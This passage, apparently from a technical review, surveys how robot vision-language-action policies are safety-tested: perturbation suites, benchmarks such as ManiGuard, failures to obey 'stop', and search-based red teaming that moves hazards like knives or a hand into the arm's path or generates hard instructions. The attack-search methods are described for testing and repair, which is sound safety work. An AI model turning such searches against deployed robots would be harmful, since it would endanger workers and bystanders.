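A newer approach is to ask a language model how different people would behave. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) used 600 synthetic descriptions of people, with details such as patience, mobility and trust in technology. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, played each person and answered questions about eight encounters with a robot. Fixed formulas turned the answers into seven settings, including walking speed (0.6 to 1.8 m/s), preferred clearance (0.3 to 1.2 metres) and reaction delay (0.15 to 1.2 seconds). ORCA, rather than the language model, then generated the walking from these settings.

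The researchers prepared 312 encounters on pavements, at crossings, in bottlenecks and in similar places. They ran every encounter with eight populations and three robot controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also ran every encounter with each population but no robot, another 2,496 runs, to measure how much the robot delayed each pedestrian. None of the controllers was learned. One avoided people at the last moment, one pulled aside early and waited, and one used ORCA.

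Tan and colleagues took 202 of the simulated people and changed only their time pressure, from little or moderate to a deadline. They then checked, for each physical layout, whether the better of two controllers became the worse one. The order reversed in 8.6 percent of comparisons by robot travel time, 22.4 percent by average pedestrian delay, and 23.9 percent by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. The deadline reduced pedestrian delay for two of the controllers and increased it for the one that pulled aside early.

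This is good evidence that a ranking of robots can depend on who is walking around them, and that researchers can easily miss this if they measure only the robot's performance. The size of the effect is much less certain. When Tan and colleagues replaced ORCA with another walking model in a smaller set of encounters, the reversal rate for average delay rose from 10.5 to 35.2 percent. In another subset, a simpler formula for turning answers into settings raised it from 24.5 to 37.5 percent. They also state that nobody has used real people to calibrate the link between descriptions and movement.

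The reversals concern delay, which is not a safety limit, and the study gives no reversal rate for collisions. The controller that pulled aside early gave pedestrians the most priority but hit them most often, in 5.4 percent of runs (about 135), compared with 2.6 percent (about 65) for the last-moment controller and 2.1 percent (about 52) for ORCA. The study's results cannot show whether learned policies would be more or less sensitive to the population. The GenSafeNav results suggest that they can be very sensitive, especially when all the pedestrians in training behave the same way.

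The runs without a robot would also be useful in a falsification test. If a pedestrian takes a wide detour only when the robot is present, the pedestrian created the clearance in that run. Engineers could limit such detours in a separate formula, which a policy that relies on pedestrians to make way would violate even in simulations where they always do.

### What would validate a simulated person

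A human model used for safety tests must accurately represent the moments in which somebody could get hurt. Ordinary recordings contain few of those moments, and realistic-looking movement is not enough to validate the model.

Measurements of how fast people reach would test the assumptions behind the safety functions. For the arm at the table, engineers need data on the fastest reaches, because the average speed does not show how often a hand exceeds 2 m/s. They also need to measure many reaches, since a small sample can easily miss the rare fast ones. Engineers can calculate hand speeds from motion-capture recordings such as those in *Human-Robot Gym*, but only for the people and tasks recorded. Thumm and Althoff took their 2 m/s from a safety standard and did not measure it at the table they simulated.

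Data on startle responses would show how long a person's hand takes to react when the arm moves unexpectedly, which way the hand goes, and whether the person freezes. A replayed recording contains no response to the simulated robot. The reaction delays in Tan and colleagues' study come from a language model's answers about urgency and trust.

Recorded near-misses would allow the most direct check. Engineers could start the simulation a few seconds before a recorded near-miss and see how often the simulated person comes as close to the robot as the real person did. If this never happens in thousands of runs, the model is missing something. Gao and colleagues note that accidents and near-misses are hard to capture in the real world. This is one reason researchers simulate them, but it also means there is little real data to compare the simulations against.

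Tan and colleagues name three collections of recordings, SCAND, THÖR and THÖR-MAGNI, that contain pedestrian movement and ordinary encounters with robots in real surroundings. They report that their ranges for speed and spacing overlap values from THÖR and related recordings. This overlap supports each range separately, but not the combinations, such as a hurried person with a slow reaction and little need for space.

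A fourth collection, PeRoI, records pedestrians near a robot and labels them as avoiding it, ignoring it or being drawn to it. Santjoko and colleagues used it to check the part of RCRA that recognises who is reacting. That part was right 84.8 percent of the time in simulation, but on PeRoI recordings with a moving robot its balanced accuracy was 73.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. The two measures differ slightly, but the drop suggests that real reactions are harder to recognise than those of ORCA pedestrians.

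These four collections cover only people walking, so they can't validate a model of a worker who reaches into a tray. A factory that already uses speed and separation monitoring could collect suitable data by saving the sensor readings from the few seconds before each protective stop.

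## Perturbation suites for vision-language-action models

Tests of vision-language-action models usually leave the person out and vary the scene and the instruction. A perturbation suite is a fixed list of such variations. Researchers start with a task the model can already do, change one factor, and compare the results. For the arm at the table, engineers might measure how often it completes the row of parts with the lamp in its usual place, then repeat the trials from the same starting states with the lamp on the other side. If success falls from 95 to 60 percent, the lamp's position accounts for the 35-point drop, apart from chance.

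Changing one factor while keeping everything else the same is difficult. Peng and colleagues restored their simulator to exactly the same state and fixed the policy's random seed. In one check, two such runs still began with camera images that differed in 39 percent of their pixels, because the renderer is not deterministic. Both runs succeeded but took different lengths of time. Engineers therefore need several repeats before they attribute a small difference to the changed factor, and a counterexample from such a simulator may not replay exactly.

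### Seven factors, one at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors in the simulated LIBERO tasks and tested ten models, some of which were versions of the same model. On the original tasks, the models succeeded in 76.5 to 97.6 percent of runs. The table shows the drop in success rate in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Factor | What changes | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
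|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position and direction of the outside camera | 62 | 19 and 91 |
| Robot start pose | the arm's initial joint angles | 60 | 45 and 88 |
| Image noise | blur and similar distortions | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Object layout | extra objects, or a moved target | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Instruction | rewording by a language model | 25 | 14 and 50 |
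| Background | textures of the room and the work surface | 23 | 3 and 65 |

The ranking of the factors depends partly on how far each one was changed. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, or rotated its position around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A camera bolted above a factory table will rarely move that far. Their smallest change, turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, is closer to what happens when someone bumps the mount.

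A second camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, lost 37 points to camera changes with a wrist camera and 79 without one. When the researchers blacked out only the outside view, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. But a wrist camera mainly captures what is close to the gripper, so a model that relies on it may have little information about a worker until a hand is near. An object near that camera can also divert the arm from its instructed target. When Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PerturBot*, their fine-tuned baseline model failed in 34 of 50 trials. A hand reaching into the tray could have the same effect.

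All the drops in the table are in task success, which does not measure safety. An arm that fails may stand still, or it may swing into the space where the worker is leaning. Engineers would also have to check every run against a safety formula to tell these failures apart.

### How much the instruction matters

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction reduced the models' performance less than most other changes did. To test whether the models understood the new wording or were hardly using the instruction, they left it blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and it got much worse only on the group with long tasks. The researchers then kept the scene and asked for a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. They concluded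 that the models largely ignore the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) supports a similar conclusion, attributing scores above 90 percent mostly to memorised links between scenes and actions.

The instruction text affects some of the models, so "largely ignore" is too strong for them. OpenVLA lost 50 points when the instruction was reworded, and the average loss was 25 points, which is large for a change that leaves the task the same.

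LIBERO itself makes the instruction easy to ignore because it typically has one task per table layout, so the camera image is enough to identify the task. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, removed this clue by writing several tasks for the same layout. If a layout has k tasks, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of the runs. They tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, with 20 runs per task:

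| Tasks | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 40 | 93.8% |
| Different object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Different destination | 13 | 0% |
| Same type of object, identified by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action instead of the original one | 3 | 31.7% |

The success rate across all 59 new tasks was 21.4 percent. Hou and Zhao checked that every new task was physically possible, but not that π0.5 had the skill to do it, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar motions. Further training on one new task raised its success rate from 3.75 to 90 percent. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0 to only 28 percent, and adding the other 39 original tasks lowered it to 4 percent. The model could learn each motion, but choosing between them from the text was much harder.

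Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They altered the instruction at 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. Then they copied internal values computed with the original instruction back into one layer at a time and measured the effect on the predicted action. Both models responded most strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", and also strongly to an empty instruction, but only weakly to rephrasing and to instructions naming objects that were not in the scene.

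The finding about directions is better supported for GR00T, where a faster approximate method agreed closely with the copying method. For π0.5, the two methods disagreed even on the sign of the effect. The study involved no robot runs, and Wulff and Cangelosi note that it shows text influences the action, not that the model interprets the text correctly.

Word order can matter too. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. They worded the same goal differently, for example asking the robot to move a mustard bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" or "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". They tested each wording from the same starting positions, for 864 runs in total.

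Stable placements were 12.2 percentage points more common when the description began with the object to be moved. For the mustard bottle, that order succeeded in 20 of 24 runs, compared with 2 of 24 for the opposite order. The opposite order worked better when a cube had to go behind a bowl, and the effects cancelled to zero across the cube scene as a whole, so that average alone would suggest that wording made no difference. Abbas and colleagues did not test vision-language-action models, so their result is a reason to run the same comparison on those models rather than evidence about them.

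A small drop after rewording is therefore ambiguous. Liu and colleagues propose a score that resolves the ambiguity by pairing edits that should leave the action unchanged with edits that should change it:

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

R is the size of the unwanted change in the action relative to the normal action, and S is the fraction of the required change that the model makes. If a paraphrase shifts the action by 10 percent and naming another object produces 30 percent of the required change, the score is 0.45. A model that ignores the instruction scores zero because S = 0, even though its R of 0 is ideal. The paper's fine-tuned π0.5 scored 0.24 for language, and 0.57 after training designed to prevent such shortcuts.

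### Telling the robot to stop

A model whose actions depend little on the wording of its instructions might also fail to follow "stop" or "wait for the person". The rewording results don't show this directly, because "stop" could be a more familiar or distinctive instruction than "tomato sauce". However, three other studies tested closely related cases in simulation.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports on six trained models that received an empty instruction. The robot started moving in every run, and with five of the models it often completed a task nobody had asked for. With two GR00T models, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started to move. After further training to hold still when there was no valid task, the robot no longer completed tasks in such cases, but it did not reliably stay still.

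Stopping a robot that is already moving was also difficult. *DeRail* (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on the instruction "remain still" and then switched to that instruction at different stages of ten tasks, but the robot still moved substantially. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several models completed a prohibited task when they took control partway through, although they did not when they started from the beginning.

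Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a written instruction will stop the robot. The results do not cover "wait for the person", which also requires the model to recognise a person and judge when that person has finished, so the concern about that instruction remains an inference.

Even a model that follows instructions can react too late, because many models plan a batch of actions and carry it out before reading the instruction again. The models that Peng and colleagues tested carried out eight actions at 20 per second, which takes 0.4 seconds. Those in the mustard experiment carried out 32 actions at 15 per second, which takes 2.1 seconds. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres in 0.4 seconds and 3.4 metres in 2.1 seconds. The *DeRail* test removed this delay by discarding the remaining actions when the instruction changed, but the robot still kept moving.

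A stop command for the arm at the table should therefore go to a safety function that halts the motors, not to the model's text input. Engineers can still test the text input by making the time of the "stop" instruction a scenario parameter and measuring how far the arm moves afterwards.

### Safety through inaction

The ManiGuard benchmark by Peng and colleagues checks safety separately from task success. It has 200 base tasks in six families, which include retrieving a cup from a cluttered table, putting an object in a drawer and closing a jar before lifting it. A finite-trace monitor checks the safety rules at every step, including rules against dropping objects, knocking them over and lifting the jar while it is open.

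Each base task also has four variants, which change the target's colour, the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room, making 1,000 scenarios in total. Peng and colleagues ran each scenario three times with seven policies and added some smaller experiments, for more than 23,000 runs in all. Three of the policies were used as released, and four were fine-tuned on demonstrations from the benchmark.

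On the base tasks, 6 to 21 percent of the fine-tuned policies' successful runs violated a safety rule, depending on the policy. Two policies, based on π0 and π0.5, each completed about 32 percent of the tasks, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points. Completion rates alone would not have shown this difference.

Counting only violations is misleading in another way. The models as released kept to the rules in 78 to 83 percent of runs, although they completed at most 1.8 percent of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of those safe runs were ones in which the arm never touched any object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues call a run "engaged" from the first such contact. The overall violation rate is then a product:

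violations per run = share of engaged runs × violation rate among engaged runs

The following figures are for the base tasks, with 600 runs per policy. Some values for engaged runs are calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Engaged runs | Violations, all runs | Violations, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 as released | 41% | 22.3% | 54% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned | 84% | 17.5% | 21% |
| π0 as released | 56% | 16.7% | 30% |
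| π0 fine-tuned | 96% | 23.8% | 25% |
| SmolVLA as released | 33% | 16.8% | 51% |
| SmolVLA fine-tuned | 89% | 37.3% | 42% |

Fine-tuning made π0 and SmolVLA safer in engaged runs, but they acted much more often, so they were more dangerous over all runs. An engineer who chose the policy with the lowest rate of unsafe behavior over all runs would pick the released version of π0, which completed almost nothing. That rate would rise as soon as further training got it to do the job.

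The overall rate matters once a robot is in use, because it determines how many violations occur per shift. The rate among engaged runs is better for comparing how carefully two policies act, provided they engage in similar tasks, which may not be true in ManiGuard. No policy violated a rule in the cluttered-table family, so each additional engaged run there lowers the rate. Without that family, the rate for fine-tuned π0.5 would be between 28 and 31 percent instead of 21. This is still far below the released version's rate of at least 54 percent, so most of the improvement is real.

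Engineers testing a robot near people should count violations only among runs, or better among individual reaches, in which the worker and the moving arm were close enough for contact. Selecting runs by whether the robot touched an object would miss some exposures, because a worker is exposed whenever the arm moves within reach, even if it never picks up a part. If engineers also count runs without exposure, a policy that freezes whenever the lighting changes will look safe, as will a cell whose scanner keeps the arm stopped for most of the day.

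ManiGuard also offers the closest available comparison to "wait for the person", because the jar has to stay on the table until its lid is closed. Peng and colleagues trained separate versions of three models with this rule written into the instruction. The share of engaged runs without a violation rose by 11 to 13 points, reaching 74 percent for π0.5, which still broke a rule in about a quarter of its engaged runs. In the stacked-object tasks, the written rule lowered the share for two of the three models.

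### Other safety suites of 2026

Several other suites also check safety during the run, but they count different things:

| Suite | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeManip* (2026) | violations of rules about order and timing, relative to the number of occasions on which each rule applied | successful runs can still contain violations |
| *HazardArena* (2026) | behaviour in pairs of matching scenes, one safe and one hazardous | training only on safe scenes increased hazardous behaviour in the matching unsafe ones |
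| *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) | violations of STL formulas, including how severe the worst one was | among 15 policies with over 90% success on tabletop tasks, 18 to 28% of runs were unsafe |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) | accumulated safety cost and time at risk, in 66 base scenarios | changes to the scene or the images reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording |

*SafeVLA-Bench* found violations in 38 to 56 percent of successful runs on kitchen tasks, compared with 6 to 21 percent in ManiGuard. These percentages are not comparable because the two suites use different rules and tasks. Both results show that a high success rate does not establish that a controller is safe.

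*ForesightSafety-VLA* found that weaker models failed more dangerously, not more cautiously. The apparent conflict with ManiGuard disappears when inaction is excluded. The released models in ManiGuard did little, but when they touched something, they violated a rule in 30 to 54 percent of runs, often almost immediately.

None of these suites can test a robot beside a worker without changes. ManiGuard's published rules don't mention people or contact force, and its only contact rule forbids the robot from touching the food. The summaries of *SafeManip* and *HazardArena* don't mention people or force limits either. *SafeVLA-Bench* comes closest because it counts excessive contact as a violation, but the other hazards in its summary concern objects and the robot itself. To apply this contact rule to a worker, engineers would have to replace its threshold with the force and pressure limits for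 each body region.

Two of the designs would be worth borrowing. Matching scenes of the same tray with and without a hand in it would show whether the policy changes its motion because of the hand. Counting violations per occasion would suit runs in which a worker reaches in many times. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates its scenarios from adjustable parameters, so engineers could add a hand more easily to a suite built that way than to a list of fixed scenes.

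### What a fixed list can show

A fixed suite can compare policies and show which single factor affects each one most. In ManiGuard, for example, a reworded instruction almost eliminated safe completions by fine-tuned SmolVLA, while a new room or a recoloured target degraded fine-tuned π0.5 the most. Engineers can use these results to decide which parameters a falsification search should vary.

The comparison loses value once developers train on the suite. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations generated with the same kinds of changes. Its success rate with altered cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with altered start poses it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The camera result shows that the model learned to handle the type of camera changes it was trained on, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a change absent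 from both the training data and the suite.

A fixed suite also doesn't find the worst case. ManiGuard tries one alternative arrangement of objects for each base task. In the jar family, that change reduced safe completions by fine-tuned π0.5 from 21 of 78 runs to none, while the number of runs with a violation changed little, from 30 to 27. Another position a few centimetres away might cause many more violations, but finding it would require a search.

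Changing one factor at a time also misses how changes interact. Suppose a policy succeeds in 96 percent of runs normally, 72 percent with image noise and 64 percent with a moved camera. If the effects were independent, noise would preserve three-quarters of the successes and the camera change two-thirds, so the policy would succeed in 48 percent of runs with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success rates than this calculation gives, so combining single-factor results this way would make the model look more reliable than it is.

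Testing every combination is impractical. With ten settings for each of the seven factors, a suite that changes one factor at a time needs 70 scenes, while covering all the combinations would take ten million. But the smaller suite does not include scenes where several factors change at once, such as a worker in a grey sleeve reaching in from an unusual side while the tray is five centimetres out of place.

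## Optimised scenes and generated video as tests of vision-language-action models

A fixed test suite includes an unusual combination of sleeve, reach and tray position only if someone thought to list it. A search can work towards such a combination because it uses the result of each safe attempt to choose the next one. Researchers who test vision-language-action models often call search-based tests red teaming, after exercises in which one team plays the opponent.

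### Moving a hazard into the arm's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for positions of a single object that would lead a policy to do something dangerous with it. They left the instruction unchanged and worked in the simulated LIBERO scenes:

1. They run a policy in the normal scene and record the gripper's path. A program marks where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 centimetres within a second, and where it repeatedly moves up and down.
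2. An annotator chooses an event to provoke, such as grasping a knife, and puts the object in one of the marked places. The annotator then runs a stand-in policy and adjusts the object by hand until that policy causes the event.
3. The annotator and a reviewer check that a robot could still do the task safely, for example by taking a path around the object.
4. The search runs the policy under test. If the event does not occur, the search moves the object one centimetre across the table, towards the point where the gripper came closest to it. For a grasping hazard, it uses the nearest point where the gripper closed.
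5. The search repeats step 4 until the event occurs or it has used ten iterations.

The search doesn't need access to the network's weights. The recorded path shows how far the arm missed the object and which direction to move the object, whereas a robustness value would show only the size of the miss. This makes the search fast, but it is narrow because it changes only two coordinates of one object and moves it by about ten centimetres at most.

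Requiring the task to stay feasible keeps the test fair, since a robot with no safe way to do its job will fail whatever its policy. In one group of scenarios, however, none of the six models completed the task in any of the 180 runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models going for the hazardous object instead of the right one. They may well be right, but no run shows that these tasks were feasible, so that claim rests on the annotators' judgement.

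### Immediate, cumulative and conditional hazards

Zhang and colleagues built 135 scenarios and ran ten trials of each with six models. The share of trials that ended in the intended violation ranged from 64.9 percent for OpenVLA to 95.5 percent for π0.5. The table groups the hazards by how they develop over time, and its averages are calculated from the published results.

| Type of hazard | Example | Scenarios | OpenVLA | π0.5 | All six models |
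|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | the gripper grasps a knife | 99 | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Cumulative | the arm keeps knocking a bowl | 22 | 86% | 97% | 94% |
| Conditional | the robot turns on a stove, then puts a book on it | 14 | 26% | 94% | 77% |

The paper's text gives lower averages for cumulative and conditional hazards, 88.9 and 66.1 percent, which do not match its own table of results.

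OpenVLA's overall rate is low almost entirely because of the 14 conditional scenarios. The overall figure gives equal weight to ten groups of scenarios, although they range in size from 3 to 35. If every scenario counted equally, OpenVLA's rate would be about 87 percent and π0.5's about 96 percent. A conditional hazard also requires the robot to complete two steps in the right order, and OpenVLA completed only 53.7 percent of the long tasks even in normal scenes. As with the inactive policies in ManiGuard, a weak model can look safer because it doesn't get far enough in the task to do harm.

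This also qualifies the study's conclusion that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. OpenVLA-OFT has a higher overall violation rate than OpenVLA (90.5 versus 64.9 percent), but both have a rate of 94.9 percent for immediate hazards. Greater capability mostly let the newer model reach hazards that the older one lacked the skill to reach, and it didn't make the newer model better at avoiding them. On average, the six models both completed the task and committed the violation in half of all trials.

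*RedVLA* covers four categories of harm, which are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot, and harm to the surroundings, such as a fire. Contact with a person is not among them. An arm that picks up a knife beside a worker is dangerous, but the monitor for that hazard checks only whether the gripper holds the knife and does not track where the blade goes next.

For the arm at the table, engineers could replace the knife with a simulated hand. Because a hand moves, they would also have to search over time, comparing the positions of hand and gripper at the same moment. Moving the hand towards the nearest point on the gripper's path is useless if the gripper passed that point two seconds earlier. Zhang and colleagues searched with the policy alone, without a scanner or protective stop.

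The researchers also tested π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms. In three tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, the policies normally succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's route. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 percent of trials, with ten trials per task. This is good evidence that the failures are not an artefact of the simulator. But the researchers arranged the real scenes by hand instead of rebuilding the ones the search had found, so the trials cannot show how many of the simulated counterexamples were spurious.

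Counterexamples can also serve as training data. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to train a small network that monitors the internal activity of π0 and halts the arm when it predicts danger. This guard reduced violations from 90.9 to 31.4 percent on familiar tasks and from 98.3 to 46.7 percent on tasks it had not been trained on. It may be a useful extra layer, but it cannot replace a protective stop because it misses between a third and a half of the dangerous runs.

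### Why a rate under search is not a rate in use

In normal scenes, π0 committed a violation in 0.5 percent of runs. Under the search, the figure was 93.2 percent. Neither number predicts how often the robot would do harm in a kitchen or a factory. That rate depends on how often each scene occurs:

rate in use = sum over all scenes of P(scene) × P(violation in that scene)

A search looks for scenes in which the policy is likely to commit a violation and ignores how often those scenes occur. Suppose someone leaves a knife on a part in one of every 10,000 cycles, and the policy grasps it 90 percent of the time. This hazard then adds nine violations per 100,000 cycles. If the knife is there in one of every 100 cycles, the hazard adds 900. The search would give a rate of 90 percent in both cases. The 0.5 percent from the normal scenes leaves this hazard out, because those scenes are tidy benchmark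 tables with no knife on them.

The 93.2 percent is the share of searches in which at least one attempt ended in the violation, not the chance of a violation in a single run of a scene that the search found. Because the policies behave partly at random, repetition alone raises this share considerably. If a scene leads to a violation in one run out of four, ten attempts produce at least one violation 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), even if the object stays in the same place throughout.

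In another experiment in the same study, Zhang and colleagues reran the scenes that had produced violations. In single runs of the scenes found using π0.5, that model repeated the violation in 59.3 percent of cases, compared with the headline figure of 95.5 percent. Before any search, the starting scenes already led to violations in 39 to 57 percent of single runs, depending on the model. Searching raised the single-run rate by about ten percentage points on average. Much of the headline rate therefore comes from repeated attempts and from the annotators, who had adjusted each scene until a stand-in policy failed.

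The counterexamples are still real, and a scene that causes a violation in 59 percent of runs is very useful to engineers who want to repair a policy. They should report the number of attempts per search and the violation rate on fresh runs alongside the search result.

In normal scenes, blurred images, blocked views and scrambled or wrong instructions greatly reduced how often π0 completed its task, but safety violations never rose above 5.2 percent. Adding one badly placed object affected safety much more. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore vary the positions of hazards and hands before varying image noise.

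### Searching over ordinary instructions

A search can also vary the wording of the task instead of the scene. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, and asked for instructions that a user might give but that might be hard for the robot. They tested the robot on these instructions in simulation and included the ones it failed as examples in the next request, so that GPT-4o would write more like them. To keep the wording varied, they generated five sets of instructions each time and used the most diverse one.

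On the CALVIN tasks, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded with 90 percent of the original instructions and 53 percent of the generated ones. Its success rate on the RLBench benchmark fell from 79 to 3 percent. When OpenVLA was asked to pick up a cola can, its success rate fell from 76 to 30.8 percent. Only the CALVIN tests used feedback from failed attempts. In the other two, the first batch of instructions caused so many failures that Karnik and colleagues did not refine it, so those drops show how sensitive the policies are to wording but can't be used to judge whether searching helps.

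Many of the failed instructions are harmless and clear. 3D-Diffuser could open a drawer when told to open the drawer, but never when told "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself." OpenVLA lifted the can when told "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed when told "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can." The researchers found no clear pattern in OpenVLA's failures, so it is hard to give a worker a list of safe phrases.

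An instruction search can also produce spurious counterexamples if the new wording no longer describes the task. The published list of the hardest instructions includes "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" for a task of pushing an object into a drawer. If the list is correct, a robot that obeyed this instruction would fail the check on the final state. Someone therefore has to read the instructions that led to failures before attributing the failures to the policy.

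Instruction searches, too, can converge on a single way of failing. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement-learning adversary designed to avoid this by producing instructions that are varied as well as effective. In tests on π0 and OpenVLA, its instructions lowered the average task success rate, which is again not a measure of safety, from 93.33 to 5.85 percent.

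Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, object that some of the instructions from embodied red teaming are unlike anything a user would normally say. Their search keeps one instruction for each of eight styles, such as casual speech, rare words or needless detail, and replaces it when it finds a better one in the same style. The score for an instruction is

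J = s(1 − s)

where s is the robot's success rate with that instruction. J is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the robot always fails. This discourages nonsense that no robot could follow. In a user study, people judged the resulting instructions more natural than those from earlier methods, although one of the examples asks the robot to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

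That score is unsuitable for a safety test. If s were the share of runs without forbidden contact, an instruction that led to contact in every run would score zero, as would one that never did, and the search would favour an instruction that led to contact only occasionally. For a robot near people, the search should minimise the robustness value of a safety formula, and a separate check should reject unnatural wording.

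There is little evidence about harm from ordinarily worded instructions. Karnik and colleagues show that 3D-Diffuser could knock objects off the table after neutral instructions, including one to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place. They give examples but don't report how often this happened, and no person was in the scene.

### Running a policy inside generated video

Building a simulated scene takes time because every object needs a shape, a surface and physical properties. A video model can instead generate the robot's camera images directly. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using Veo 2, which generates video from text. They trained it further on recordings of robots to predict the camera images that would follow from the current ones and a series of planned robot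 poses.

To create a new scene, the researchers take a real photograph from the camera above the table and tell an image editor what to change, such as adding a toy or a pink brush. If the robot is to handle the new object, they also change the instruction, for example from putting the banana in a bowl to putting the brush there. The editor changes only one of the robot's four camera views, so another version of Veo generates the other three to match. The policy receives the four images and the instruction, and chooses its next movements. Veo generates what the cameras would then see, the policy responds to those images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

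Predictive red teaming, which Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025, also edits images of normal scenes. According to Choromanski and colleagues, it uses only the first image and predicts the policy's performance from how unusual that image is. It never runs the policy, so it can't show what the arm would do. The Veo study does run the policy, and it also calls its own safety tests predictive red teaming.

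For those tests, the researchers generated pairs of scenes and requests. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, judging the danger required both the picture and the request, and something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles the user meant. Scenes could include a person in the workspace whom a wrong movement could injure. The researchers left out requests whose wording alone showed they were dangerous, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

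In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper went for the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

The hand case resembles the worker at the table more closely than anything in *RedVLA*, but it is a single example. Choromanski and colleagues report no rate of hand contact and no comparison with the same request without "Quick", so it is unclear whether the policy would have ignored the hand without the hurried wording. The method is also not yet a falsification search, because the outcome of one video does not influence the next scene. Engineers could make it one by having the editor move the hand closer to the gripper's path after each safe run.

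### Agreement with real trials

The study compared the videos with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. In normal scenes, Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Ranking the versions by predicted success rate gave a similar order to ranking them by real success rate, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The videos can therefore help an engineer choose between two policies, but not determine a policy's actual success rate.

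They then tested the version that did best in normal scenes under four changes: a different background, added small toys, added large toys, and a request for an unfamiliar object. The videos correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. To measure ranking errors, the researchers found, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the videos ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.06, so the videos misordered only conditions with similar real success rates. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because, with only one point for each of the four changes, unrelated numbers would reach a correlation this high about 7 percent of the time.

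All of these comparisons concern task success. The only checks on the safety tests are the rebuilt examples, which all started from videos that showed danger. Nobody rebuilt a sample of scenes in which the video looked safe, so the study gives no estimate of how many hazards the videos failed to show. Wan and colleagues point out that a person who scores a generated run has to judge both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video matches what would really have happened. The second judgement is especially hard when the robot does nothing wrong, because there is no striking event to check.

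Choromanski and colleagues report that the model has difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, and that in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The videos are limited to eight seconds, which excludes longer tasks. At a table where the worker reaches in every half-minute, an eight-second video covers about a quarter of the time between two reaches. Human scoring also limits how many videos anyone can test.

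### Whether generated video can show force

Video doesn't show force directly, so a gripper resting on a hand can look almost the same as one pressing hard on it, although the difference determines whether the contact stays within a power and force limit. With the chest stiffness that Svarny and colleagues used, 25,000 newtons per metre, the chest compresses by 9.6 millimetres at their limit of 240 newtons and by 12 millimetres at 300 newtons, a clear violation. A tester would have to see that difference of about 2 millimetres in images from a model that has trouble with contact.

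In principle, the tester could also compare where the policy told the arm to go with where the arm appears to stop. If the hand holds the arm back by a visible distance, the controller is pushing against it, with a force that depends on the controller's settings. This works only if the video model has learned how far a hand would hold the arm back. Agreement on whether a banana ends up in a bowl is not evidence that it has.

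Generated video can more plausibly show what happens before contact: whether the gripper heads for the hand, which part of the body it would touch first and roughly how fast it is moving. Engineers could use it to look for approaches towards the hand, then find the contact force by recreating each one in a physics simulator or on a real robot with a measuring device in place of the hand.

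## How much a test campaign covers

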